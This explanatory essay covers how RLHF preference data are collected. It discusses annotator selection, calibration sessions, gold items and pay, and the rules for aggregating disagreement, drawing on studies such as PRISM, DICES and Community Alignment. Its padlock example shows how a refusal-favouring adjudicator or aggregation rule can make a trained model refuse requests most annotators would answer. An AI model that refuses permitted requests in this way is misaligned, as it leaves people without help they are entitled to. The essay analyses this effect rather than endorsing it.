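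Under that model, two annotators can each agree with the researchers 65 percent of the time for different reasons. The first always pays attention but firmly disagrees on 35 percent of items. The second shares the researchers' views but pays attention to only 30 percent of items and guesses on the rest, matching the researchers on half of those by chance. If both label the same items again, the first repeats every answer. The second pays attention both times on only 9 percent of items, so she repeats about 55 percent of her answers, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing alone.

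Careful annotators also change their answers when a preference is weak or formed on the spot, so inconsistency is an imperfect sign of carelessness. Self-consistency checks also can't detect a firm belief that is wrong. But they let a developer dismiss an annotator on grounds that don't depend on whether she shares its opinions.

### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

In 2022, Anthropic instead let MTurk workers start, then reviewed the most prolific, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. It decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also be better judges of replies, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller,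 more heavily checked dataset.

Anthropic had tried the usual methods of assessing workers. Workers reviewed one another's conversations, but those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to pick. Dismissing people for low agreement would have penalised them for collecting labels on hard questions. Scoring workers by their performance as reviewers didn't help either, because those scores matched the researchers' own spot checks poorly.

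The researchers later compared their own choices with their workers' on about 320 pairs and found that the two matched only about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor. Their largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, possibly because training on many people's labels averages out some of their individual errors.

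Anthropic still selected its annotators, but on different grounds. Writing checks favour fluent, inventive English speakers, and nobody tested whether they value candour or caution differently from other people. The data also depended heavily on a few people. If 20 people supply 80 percent of the labels, each supplies 4 percent on average, which is enough for one person's habits to affect the reward model.

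### Who labels which item

Anthropic regularly sent priority tasks to about 30 selected workers. Other MTurk workers mostly got "red-team" tasks, in which they tried to provoke harmful replies. The harmlessness data therefore came partly from people outside the group that did most of the regular work. If those workers had different standards, some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the data may have come from this difference. Anthropic published no comparison that would settle this.

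OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, which improves accuracy but leaves specialist topics to whoever feels confident about them. Some employers seem to match people to tasks much less carefully. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent of workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

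Annotators who write their own prompts also choose which topics they judge. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, that older people discussed elections more than younger people, and that Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. So even with a balanced set of participants, women's judgements make up a larger share of PRISM's data on gender than of its data as a whole.

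### What varied samples show

PRISM's design lets researchers compare how different people judge replies. It recruited English-speaking participants through the research platform Prolific. They included samples matched to census data in the UK and the US, with at least 300 people in each, and people from 33 other national studies. Participants held conversations of their own choosing and rated the replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. Kirk and colleagues note that the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

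Rankings of the 21 models varied with the participants. Relative to their overall ranks, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US, llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings of the top models. But participants' preferences differed even when they wrote nearly the same prompt, so the differences were not only due to the topics they chose. In one group of matching prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

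The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, identified each group's favourite model and measured how the wider sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model with a lower average rating. Groups of 100 American men chose models that the US sample as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose models with a slightly higher average rating across the whole population than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed. Even the most popular model in the US was chosen only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others.

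PRISM usually has one person per prompt, so it is poorly suited to showing how people differ over a single reply. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had all 123 recruits rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for equal numbers of Americans in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. After removing 19 recruits for poor work, they had 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five.

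A small panel can easily misrepresent the opinion of a larger population. If 40 percent of a large population would call a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three will produce an "unsafe" majority about 35 percent of the time, so the label depends on who is on the panel. With 104 ratings, researchers can draw many small panels from the data and measure how much the label varies.

DICES also shows that it is hard to describe a group as having one opinion. By one measure of agreement, Latino and Latina raters agreed with each other significantly more than raters in other racial groups did. By two other measures, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

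### How much demographics explain

If groups differ, knowing an annotator's age or gender should help predict her labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans gave to online comments. The basic model learned each annotator's habits from her own labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A third kept that component but assigned annotators to groups at random, so any gain that came only from a larger model would appear there too.

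Grouping annotators by their real attributes improved predictions no more than grouping them at random. Predictions for women scored 62.2 out of 100 in the basic model, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences was significant for any of the four attributes.

The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual resembles the average of her group. But the experiment does not show that demographics are irrelevant to recruitment. The models already had usually about 20 labels from each annotator, which may have provided any information her gender would have added. Orlikowski and colleagues also considered only one attribute at a time and used a broad notion of toxicity. They expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups.

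A group difference can be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still matter to a dataset. Suppose 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men call a certain comment toxic. In an evenly mixed pool, gender accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance in the labels:

$$\frac{(0.60-0.55)^2}{0.55\times 0.45} \approx 0.01$$

Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one would move the verdict from an even split to 60/40. If the labels were choices between two replies, that shift would correspond to a score difference of 0.4. Balancing a pool by gender is therefore a reasonable way to keep the average from drifting, but one woman's labels do not represent the views of women in general.

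### Why varied annotators can produce uniform data

Annotators can choose only among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta paper that introduced Community Alignment, gives the example of a user who says she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, religious and secular annotators may make the same choices, and the dataset would then not record their disagreement.

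Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose between replies to 20 everyday prompts. The team had written most of the replies to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual autonomy. Participants in every country varied widely on both. In English, all 21 language models tested gave replies that leaned almost entirely towards the secular and autonomous ends, and matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

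When the team drew four replies from one model in the usual way, about 15 percent of the sets contained at least one traditional reply and about 30 percent contained at least one survival-oriented one. When the team asked the model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

The team then tested whether this limited what a chatbot could learn. A language model simulated the annotator, always picking the reply closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. Chatbots trained on its choices among PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, barely moved towards the value. With the deliberately varied replies, which came from a single model, they beat their untrained versions about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The simulated annotator had the same preference in both cases, so the difference came from the replies. The model that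 simulated the annotator also graded the results, which could inflate the gains but would not easily explain this difference.

Community Alignment puts this into practice with human annotators.

| | Anthropic's public dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

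The Community Alignment dataset includes 2,215 annotators in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For each opening prompt, annotators saw three replies designed to differ from one another and one ordinary reply. At least ten people annotated some of the prompts, so researchers can see directly where they disagreed. A February 2026 version of the paper still describes Community Alignment as the largest open multilingual preference dataset. OpenAI's CoVal data, released in 2026, come from far fewer people.

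### Matching the pool to the purpose

If a developer wants annotators to extend its own judgement, the shift from 50/50 to 79/21 is what it wants from an entry test. OpenAI also had a practical reason to keep its team small, since researchers could stay in close contact with 40 people working full time.

For questions of fact, annotators' expertise matters more than their agreement or representativeness. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though their instructions warned them about invented links. A larger or more representative group would not have fixed this if most of its members had not checked the links either. Anthropic's reward model also scored a fluent account of US presidential elections far above a reply that admitted not knowing, although the account gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers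 wrote that example themselves, and the model may have scored it wrongly partly because it was unlike the training data.

A developer who wants to learn what the public thinks, or to let the public decide, needs a representative sample, and an agreement test would distort it. The developer still has to deal with careless work, and *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* warns that spam is common on MTurk. But the developer can look for signs of carelessness that don't depend on annotators' opinions. Community Alignment used attention tests and had people audit annotators' written explanations. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

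Uneven recruitment, or even a neutral filter, can leave a sample unbalanced. DICES aimed for equal numbers in three age bands, but its final 104 raters included 49 from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. A developer that averaged their ratings without adjusting for age would give the youngest band nearly half the weight.

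## What training and calibration sessions do to annotators' judgements

Developers usually train annotators before using their labels. Training often includes a calibration session, in which annotators label the same items, compare answers and agree on how to read the guidelines. Agreement rises whether the session clears up misunderstandings or teaches annotators to give answers they don't believe in.

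### A calibration session, step by step

In *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) first take annotators through the guidelines clause by clause, then have them annotate Chinese court judgments using the cycle of labelling, discussion and revision used in corpus annotation.

Suppose six annotators go through this cycle with the two replies to the funeral poem, and the user has mentioned that the funeral is tomorrow. Four choose the praise and two choose the suggested cuts. In the discussion, one of the two realises she missed the date and thought there was time to revise. The other saw the date but thinks honest advice is kinder even now. The project lead rules in favour of the praise and adds a sentence about grieving users to the guidelines. In the next round, all six choose praise on a similar item. The two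 who had disagreed now give identical labels, although one has corrected a misreading and the other has set aside a value judgement.

Projects differ in what they treat as an error. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored the same ten pieces of AI advice from 0 to 3, discussed gaps of two points or more, and looked for biases such as consistently scoring one quality too low. But if one rater always scores lower, someone has to decide which rater is biased. *SafeTutors* (2026), a project on the safety of AI tutors, used gold labels as its standard. After a group discussion, annotators could start the main task only if they had matched at least 80 percent of the gold labels in a pilot round.

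Agreement doesn't always rise steadily from one calibration session to the next. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labelled psychological defences in conversations and met after each of four rounds. Their kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.43, then rose to 0.64 and 0.67. The gain lasted into the full run, when they again worked independently and their kappa was 0.64.

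Repeating rounds until agreement is acceptable can also pass annotators whose underlying agreement is still below the target. Suppose two annotators would agree on 75 percent of items in the long run, the target is 80 percent, and each round has 40 items. They will reach the target by luck in about 30 percent of rounds. Over three rounds, they have about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of reaching it at least once, even if the discussions change nothing.

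In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators agreed on only 65 percent of 120 items for one question. They relabelled that question once, independently, and agreement rose to 74 percent. The researchers kept the original labels and ran no further rounds to reach a target. In *FREA* (2026), a chemistry project, the researchers measured agreement on 759 new items and excluded the 41 that annotators had settled together.

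### The written rule and the group's habits

Survey researchers have long trained people to sort answers to open-ended questions into categories, a task they call coding. They usually assume that training raises agreement because it helps coders understand the coding scheme. Bernts and Hak (1993), in *Codeertraining* ("Coder training"), examined five passages from recorded conversations between a researcher and two coders. They concluded that the coders agreed partly because they had picked up practical rules during training that were independent of the coding instructions. They warned that the apparent success of coder training might be an artefact of the training itself, and urged researchers to use stricter controls.

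Five passages involving two coders show that this can happen, but not how often. In the poem example, the lead might remark that when two replies are close, she picks the one that ends by offering further help. If the others adopt her habit, agreement will rise and the reward model will learn to favour such endings, even though the guidelines don't mention them.

In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), one annotator recalled long group debates about definitions, "which influenced how we rated the responses". Such debates may improve a definition, but unless someone writes the new definition down, only the people who were present will know it.

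*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) shows how training can lead annotators to agree on a rule that conflicts with earlier labels. Annotators judged whether a later Chinese government directive continued, expanded, restricted or reversed an earlier one, or was unrelated to it. The first gold labels followed an instruction to mark pairs as unrelated only if their subjects clearly differed. The stricter final guidelines required related directives to govern the same programme, regime or initiative.

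Chang and colleagues had two new annotators study a guide and 90 worked pairs, then label 30 test pairs independently. The annotators agreed with each other on 67 percent of the pairs but matched the gold labels on only 17 and 13 percent. The gap was so wide partly because the researchers had chosen many pairs on which the two rules conflicted. They conclude that calibration made the annotators agree on the strict rule but could not establish whether it was the right one. The researchers report results only from after the training, so it is unclear how much of the agreement the training produced.

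If a preference project revises its guidelines between weekly batches, its labels may be made under different rules. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend recording which version of the guidelines applied to each label.

Annotators can also simply learn the expected answers. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainees labelled messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then saw the reference labels and revised their own. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65 to 92 percent. According to the paper, the 92 percent figure measures how much trainees responded to the reference labels, not how reliably they would label without them.

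People are poor judges of whether their group has reached a common view. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), most students reported that their group had reached consensus, although measured agreement was usually only moderate. Even students who had calculated the agreement coefficient themselves made this mistake.

Annotating also changes annotators' judgements. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) found that people labelling attempts at social influence became faster and more confident, and noticed more about the influencer's intentions and the possible consequences. One person's early and late labels may therefore reflect different levels of understanding, even if the guidelines stay the same.

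### Teaching people how to choose

RLHF algorithms assume a particular rule for how people turn their goals into choices. Researchers usually try to find a more accurate rule, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow the assumed rule when choosing.

Their participants learned to drive a van around a grid. They lost a point for each move, or two on brick. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short routes, usually of three moves. One route might include a coin and score −2, while the other scores −3 but ends much nearer the destination.

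The first route is better under the "score so far" rule, called partial return. The second is better under the "best prospects" rule because it leaves a higher possible final score. In this grid, the "best prospects" rule is equivalent to regret, which measures how far a route falls short of the best possible decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups and ran five experiments. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift towards the intended rule.

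| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Choices matching the rule, control → changed | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant numbers | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75%* | Better |
| | Best prospects | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76%* | Better |
| Trained people in the rule | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76%* | Worse |
| | Best prospects | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75%* | Better |
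| Trained them, then changed the task | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60% → 86%* | Better |
| | Best prospects | 10 / 10 | 73% → 73% | Better |
| Changed only the question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65%* | Better |
| | Best prospects | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | Better |
| Changed only the question, on a grid with random jumps | Best prospects | 10 / 10 | 68% → 69% | Better |
| | Best decisions | 10 / 10 | 66% → 61% | Mixed |

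In the first experiment, participants saw each route's score so far or the figures for its prospects, but nobody told them to use these numbers. Their choices still moved strongly towards the displayed measure (p < 0.01 for both rules, Mann–Whitney test). Ordinary preference projects can't display such figures, because nobody knows the true reward for a reply to a poem, but they can display an AI-written note about each reply, and annotators might follow that just as readily.

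The second experiment most resembled a calibration session. Participants learned to calculate the relevant number and judged six practice pairs without guidance. The researchers then taught them the rule with a worked example and corrected their answers on six more pairs. Next, they warned participants how not to choose and corrected their answers on another six. Participants then labelled 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. Both trained groups' labels moved towards the rule they had been taught (p < 0.01, on a Wilcoxon test that compared labels for the same pairs).

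The trained groups also answered a different question, so this result doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the new question. The control group had to say which path they preferred, while one trained group had to say which path had the highest score so far. A participant could use arithmetic to answer the second question correctly while preferring the other path.

Some participants apparently followed a rule they did not always agree with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the best-prospects rule and 4.2 for the score-so-far rule, yet both groups followed their rules in about three-quarters of choices. Training can therefore produce labels that fit a rule whether or not the annotators believe in it.

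### When the task or the question changed

In the third experiment, participants learned a rule with the van, then guided a spaceship on a grid with different rewards. Training in the score-so-far rule carried over to the new task (p < 0.01), but training in the best-prospects rule made no detectable difference. The best-prospects group found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to work out the relevant number, although they agreed with their rule more. The researchers suspect mental fatigue. They also note that the control group already matched the best-prospects rule 73 percent of the time, so training had less room to help.

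The fourth experiment changed only the wording of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards choosing by the score so far (p < 0.05), but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. The fifth experiment added tunnels that sent the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. Neither of its new questions significantly moved choices towards the intended rule. The one designed to favour good prospects instead moved people significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

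To test whether the shifts mattered for training, the researchers fitted rewards to the choices, worked out the best way to drive under those rewards, and checked how well it did under the real ones. Most changes led to near-optimal driving more often. Training people to judge by score so far was an exception, even though they had followed the rule. The algorithm needed pairs in which one route finished early, and the randomly generated pairs included too few. Adding 50 artificial examples improved the results. Getting people to follow a rule more closely therefore doesn't guarantee better learned rewards if the items don't suit the algorithm.

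Conversely, learned rewards improved after best-prospects training on the new task, although people's choices matched the rule no better than the control group's. The researchers compared the reward results by looking at performance curves, without statistical tests, so some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance.

The later experiments had nine or ten people in each group, and their statistical tests treated each person's choices as separate data points, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers also replaced participants who misunderstood the task or preferred a route that ended at a sheep. In the second experiment, this removed 9 of the 19 people given score-so-far training but only 1 of the 11 given best-prospects training, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

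### What a game with known rewards can show

Because everyone learned the same point values, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could work out which route each rule favoured and compare the learned rewards with the real ones. The shared values also make the experiments good evidence that training and displays can change labels by changing how annotators turn a goal into choices, without changing the goal itself.

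The experiments can't show what training does to moral or stylistic judgement. The poem has no true score to compare the labels with. If an annotator starts choosing praise after a session, she may now understand the question differently, care more about kindness, or just be clicking what the lead wants.

Participants also had no reason to care about coins and sheep before the study, so following the rule didn't require them to give up a conviction. Annotators with strong views about honesty might resist training more, or they might give way more easily because no calculation can prove them right. The grid experiments don't show which is more likely.

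The difference between the two rules also matters less for most current preference data. As the researchers point out, the rules differ when a choice affects later steps, but annotators usually judge a single reply. The difference would matter in a long tutoring conversation, where one chatbot might give the answer at once and another might prepare the student to solve the next problem.

### How gold items, pay and dismissal extend calibration

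A project can keep correcting annotators after the first session by hiding gold items among the ordinary ones. It can then tell annotators which gold items they got wrong, or link the results to pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test based on gold items.

In one model, annotators earn a bonus for passing a test made of gold items, whose correct answers are already known, and they adjust their effort to the test. With more gold items, a careful annotator can be surer of her bonus, but she can also relax a little and still pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 10 items to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 4.5. If effort were fixed at a level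 safely above the pass mark, the variance would fall exponentially with n.

Liu and colleagues recommend gold items that look like ordinary items but have a near-certain answer. They use a reward model to find the pairs on which it is most confident, and people can then check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model matched the human label on more than 90 percent of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

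An experiment with 90 annotators compared hidden gold items with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". The gold items better separated people who did well on the remaining questions from people who did badly. The researchers suggest that gold items influence behaviour more strongly, but they may just be better at detecting existing carelessness.

Using a reward model's confidence to select pairs can also pass old values on to new annotators. If the model has learned to favour long replies, it may select pairs in which the longer reply is the "right" answer, and annotators who prefer brevity will then lose their bonus. Human checks should catch some of these cases, unless the checkers also favour long replies.

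Gold labels can also be plainly wrong. Chang and colleagues later audited theirs and changed 60 of them to "unrelated", often because one city's directive can't revise another city's policy. Three of the relabelled pairs were in the 30-pair test, and both new annotators had already called all three unrelated. If their pay had depended on matching the gold labels, these correct answers would have counted against them.

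Pay affects contested items most. Suppose an annotator prefers the frank reply to the ibuprofen question but suspects that the gold answer is the cautious one. Since she can't tell whether this is a gold item, choosing the frank reply may cost her the bonus, while choosing the cautious one costs her nothing. Even if few items are gold, her safest policy is to guess what the project wants every time. This suits a developer that wants its own judgement applied, but the labels then fail to record the annotator's judgement when that is their purpose. Restricting gold items to cases with clear answers reduces the problem, provided annotators know about the restriction.

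Annotators can learn things from dismissals that no guideline contains. In the 2026 report on OpenAI's contractors, one contractor told Cox that using AI is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, or to tell contractors what raised suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

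There are good reasons to ban contractors from using chatbots. If ten contractors ask the same chatbot which reply is better, the dataset may record one model's judgement as agreement between ten people. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, its training data then includes its own existing preferences, labelled as human. But when the criteria for detecting chatbot use are secret, honest contractors can't correct a false suspicion. They may learn to work more slowly and avoid certain punctuation, neither of which improves their judgement of replies.

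### What calibration gets right

Many annotators misunderstand their task. In the grid experiment that changed only the question, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention, even though all of them had completed a tutorial. Leaving their mistakes uncorrected would add noise without protecting any dissenting values. When annotators are hired to apply the developer's judgement, the session is meant to teach them to set their own aside.

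Discussion can also give annotators good reasons to change their minds. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people who labelled anti-autistic language came to understand one another's perspectives through group discussion and changed their preferences about which labels to use. An annotator who changes her view after hearing how a phrase affects others may hold the new view more firmly than the old one.

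Calibration sessions do not always make annotators rate alike. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated recorded customer-service calls after a structured calibration meeting. On a five-point scale for clarity of speech, one annotator's ratings still averaged 3.74 and another's 4.85.

### Telling a correction from a change of values

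Written summaries of the user's request, like those in Project Lily, could help distinguish the two dissenters in the poem example if annotators wrote one before the discussion and another after it. If an annotator's summary changes along with her choice, for instance to include the date of the funeral, she has probably corrected a misreading. If only her choice changes, the discussion has affected how she weighs the facts or what she is willing to say.

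To find out whether training has changed an annotator's mind or only taught her the rule, project staff could ask her afterwards which reply the guidelines favour and which she prefers. Her answers should differ if she has learned the rule without accepting it, and match if she has changed her mind. They might also match because she wants to please the project lead, so her second answer should be anonymous and have no effect on her pay.

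Detecting unwritten habits requires comparing groups of annotators. Two groups could train separately with the same guidelines, then label new items that the guidelines don't clearly cover. If the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups differ, they have probably learned something from their trainers or colleagues that isn't in the guidelines. Comparing them with people who have read the revised guidelines but attended no session would provide a further check.

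When discussion corrects misreadings, the annotators who change their answers should also be the ones who had the facts wrong, even if that is sometimes the lead or most of the group. If the minority nearly always changes its answer, whatever the item, pressure to conform is a more likely explanation. A project can check this only if it keeps the labels from before the discussion.

The disagreement that remains is harder to interpret. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) argues that its annotators' disagreements reflected real differences, not unclear guidelines, because all five people gave different labels on only about 1 percent of items. But a word with two plausible meanings would split the annotators into two groups, so unclear guidelines could cause disagreement without producing five different labels. The interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend could show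 whether this happened.

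## What happens to values when disagreement is settled

Trained annotators still disagree about some pairs, and the developer has to turn their labels into something a reward model can learn from, a step known as aggregation. Changing the aggregation rule can reverse which reply the model learns to prefer, even if every annotator's answer stays the same.

Suppose a user says she left her ladder in a neighbour's shed, the neighbour is away until Sunday, and she wants to open the padlock without a key. One reply explains how, and the other declines and suggests phoning the neighbour. In a large pool of annotators, 60 percent prefer the explanation and 40 percent prefer the refusal. The dataset contains 1,000 pairs like this one, and three randomly chosen annotators label each pair.

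### Four reasons for a split vote

If one annotator disagrees with the other two, she may have made a slip, such as clicking the wrong button or overlooking a word. The project can ask her again or collect more labels for the pair from other people, who are unlikely to make the same slip.

Annotators may disagree because the guideline is unclear. If it forbids "help with break-ins", they have to decide whether fetching one's own ladder counts. Collecting more labels would only show how many people read the phrase each way, so the project has to rewrite the rule and relabel the affected pairs. Better rules don't remove all disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, agreement after a pilot round and revised guidelines still ranged from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 for judging medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting bills into categories.

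The item itself may be ambiguous. The user does not say whether her neighbour would mind. One annotator may imagine friends who share tools, while another imagines a long feud, so they choose differently even if they have the same values and read the rule the same way. The project can add the missing fact to the prompt or include a reply that asks for it. If real users often leave such facts out, the annotators' disagreement is evidence that the chatbot should ask.

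The annotators may also have different values. Two people can picture the same neighbour, follow the same rule and still disagree about how much the user's convenience should count against someone else's property. Neither has made a mistake that the project could correct. In Coyne's terms, a developer that hired annotators to extend its own judgement can settle the disagreement with a ruling, but one that wants to learn or follow public opinion has to keep the disagreement in its data.

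All four causes can produce the same two-to-one vote, so a project that stores only the votes can't tell which remedy it needs.

### What annotators disagree about in practice

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

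They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
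| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short reply, the vote could look like a preference about length. When three of the researchers categorised the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Some disputes about length may also come from unclear guidelines, since a rule about length would settle them.

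Only about one in 20 diverging pairs involved a choice between complying and refusing, as in the padlock example, but such choices are a large part of what people worry about when they ask which values a chatbot has.

### One thousand pairs under eight rules

If three annotators are chosen at random for each pair, all three choose the answer on an average of 216 of the 1,000 padlock pairs (1,000 × 0.6³). Two of the three choose it on 432 pairs, one on 288 and none on 64, so 720 pairs are disputed. The last column of the table gives the Bradley–Terry score difference for each result.

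| How the project settles disagreement | Labels favouring the answer | Answer's score minus refusal's |
|---|---|---|
| Collect one label per pair | 60% | +0.41 |
| Keep all three labels | 60% | +0.41 |
| Majority vote | 65% | +0.61 |
| Drop disputed pairs | 77% | +1.22 |
| Weight annotators by estimated accuracy | 94% | +2.68 |
| Discussion, if refusers argue harder | 43% | −0.27 |
| Adjudicator who favours refusal | 22% | −1.29 |
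| Adjudicator who favours answering | 94% | +2.68 |

Suppose 60 percent of an annotator pool prefers one kind of answer, and three annotators drawn at random from the pool label each of 1,000 pairs. On average, all three will favour that answer in 216 pairs and two of the three in another 432, so majority vote records a preference for it in 648 pairs, or about 65 percent. Larger panels exaggerate the majority more. The share rises to 68 percent with five annotators per pair and 85 percent with 25. A developer that pays for more labels per pair but trains only on the majority verdict therefore gets data that is further from the pool's actual 60 percent.

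Dropping disputed pairs leaves 280, of which 216 favour the answer. It also removes most of the data on this kind of request while leaving uncontroversial requests almost untouched. The original public release of HelpSteer2 similarly left out samples with high disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues note.

The result of a discussion depends on who gives way. If the annotator in the minority always does, discussion produces the same labels as majority vote. But suppose annotators who favour refusal argue harder, so that a lone refuser persuades her two colleagues half the time, while a lone supporter of answering never persuades hers. Then the labels on 216 of the 432 pairs with one refuser switch from the answer to the refusal, and the refusal is preferred in most pairs.

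A senior adjudicator has the most influence. If she always sides with refusal, her 720 decisions on disputed pairs and the 64 unanimous refusals give 784 labels for refusal. One who always favours answering produces 936 labels for the answer. With the same annotators and votes, the choice of adjudicator moves the score difference from −1.29 to +2.68.

Keeping all three labels gives the same 60 percent as collecting one label per pair, but costs three times as much. With the extra labels, the developer can see how annotators divided on each pair, which helps it find bad guidelines and ambiguous prompts.

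### Where refusing starts to win

In the earlier series of increasingly worrying lock-picking requests, refusing began to score higher at the point where annotators split 50/50. Majority vote and dropping disputed pairs don't move that point, because both rules treat the two replies alike, but they do make the score difference grow faster on either side of it.

The adjudicator who favours refusal raises the level of support for answering at which the labels are evenly divided. Under her rule, a request is labelled for answering only when all three annotators choose the answer. They do so half the time when 79 percent of the pool favours answering (0.79³ is about 0.5). The trained model would therefore refuse some requests that more than three-quarters of annotators would answer.

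This shift can matter more than an exaggerated majority. With τ at 0.1, an accurate 60/40 split already leads an initially neutral model to favor the answer by about 58 to 1. Users would hardly notice the further increase from majority vote, but they would notice a model that refused. The size of the score difference still matters when other qualities also affect the score. If a reward model gives refusals an extra 0.8 for politeness, that would outweigh a difference of 0.41 in the answer's favor, but not one of 1.22.

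The same problem arises when a language model is the adjudicator. Zhang and colleagues had one judge MultiPref pairs, and it picked a winner about as often when annotators diverged (74 percent) as when they agreed (73 percent). When annotators disagreed over whether to comply or refuse, it chose the complying reply 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

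It makes sense to give more weight to the votes of more accurate annotators, but a project usually has no answer key to measure accuracy against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records by estimating observers' error rates when patients' true conditions are unknown.

Their method starts with a guess at the true label of each item, such as the majority label. It compares each person's labels with those guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of error. It then recalculates its guesses, giving more weight to people with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

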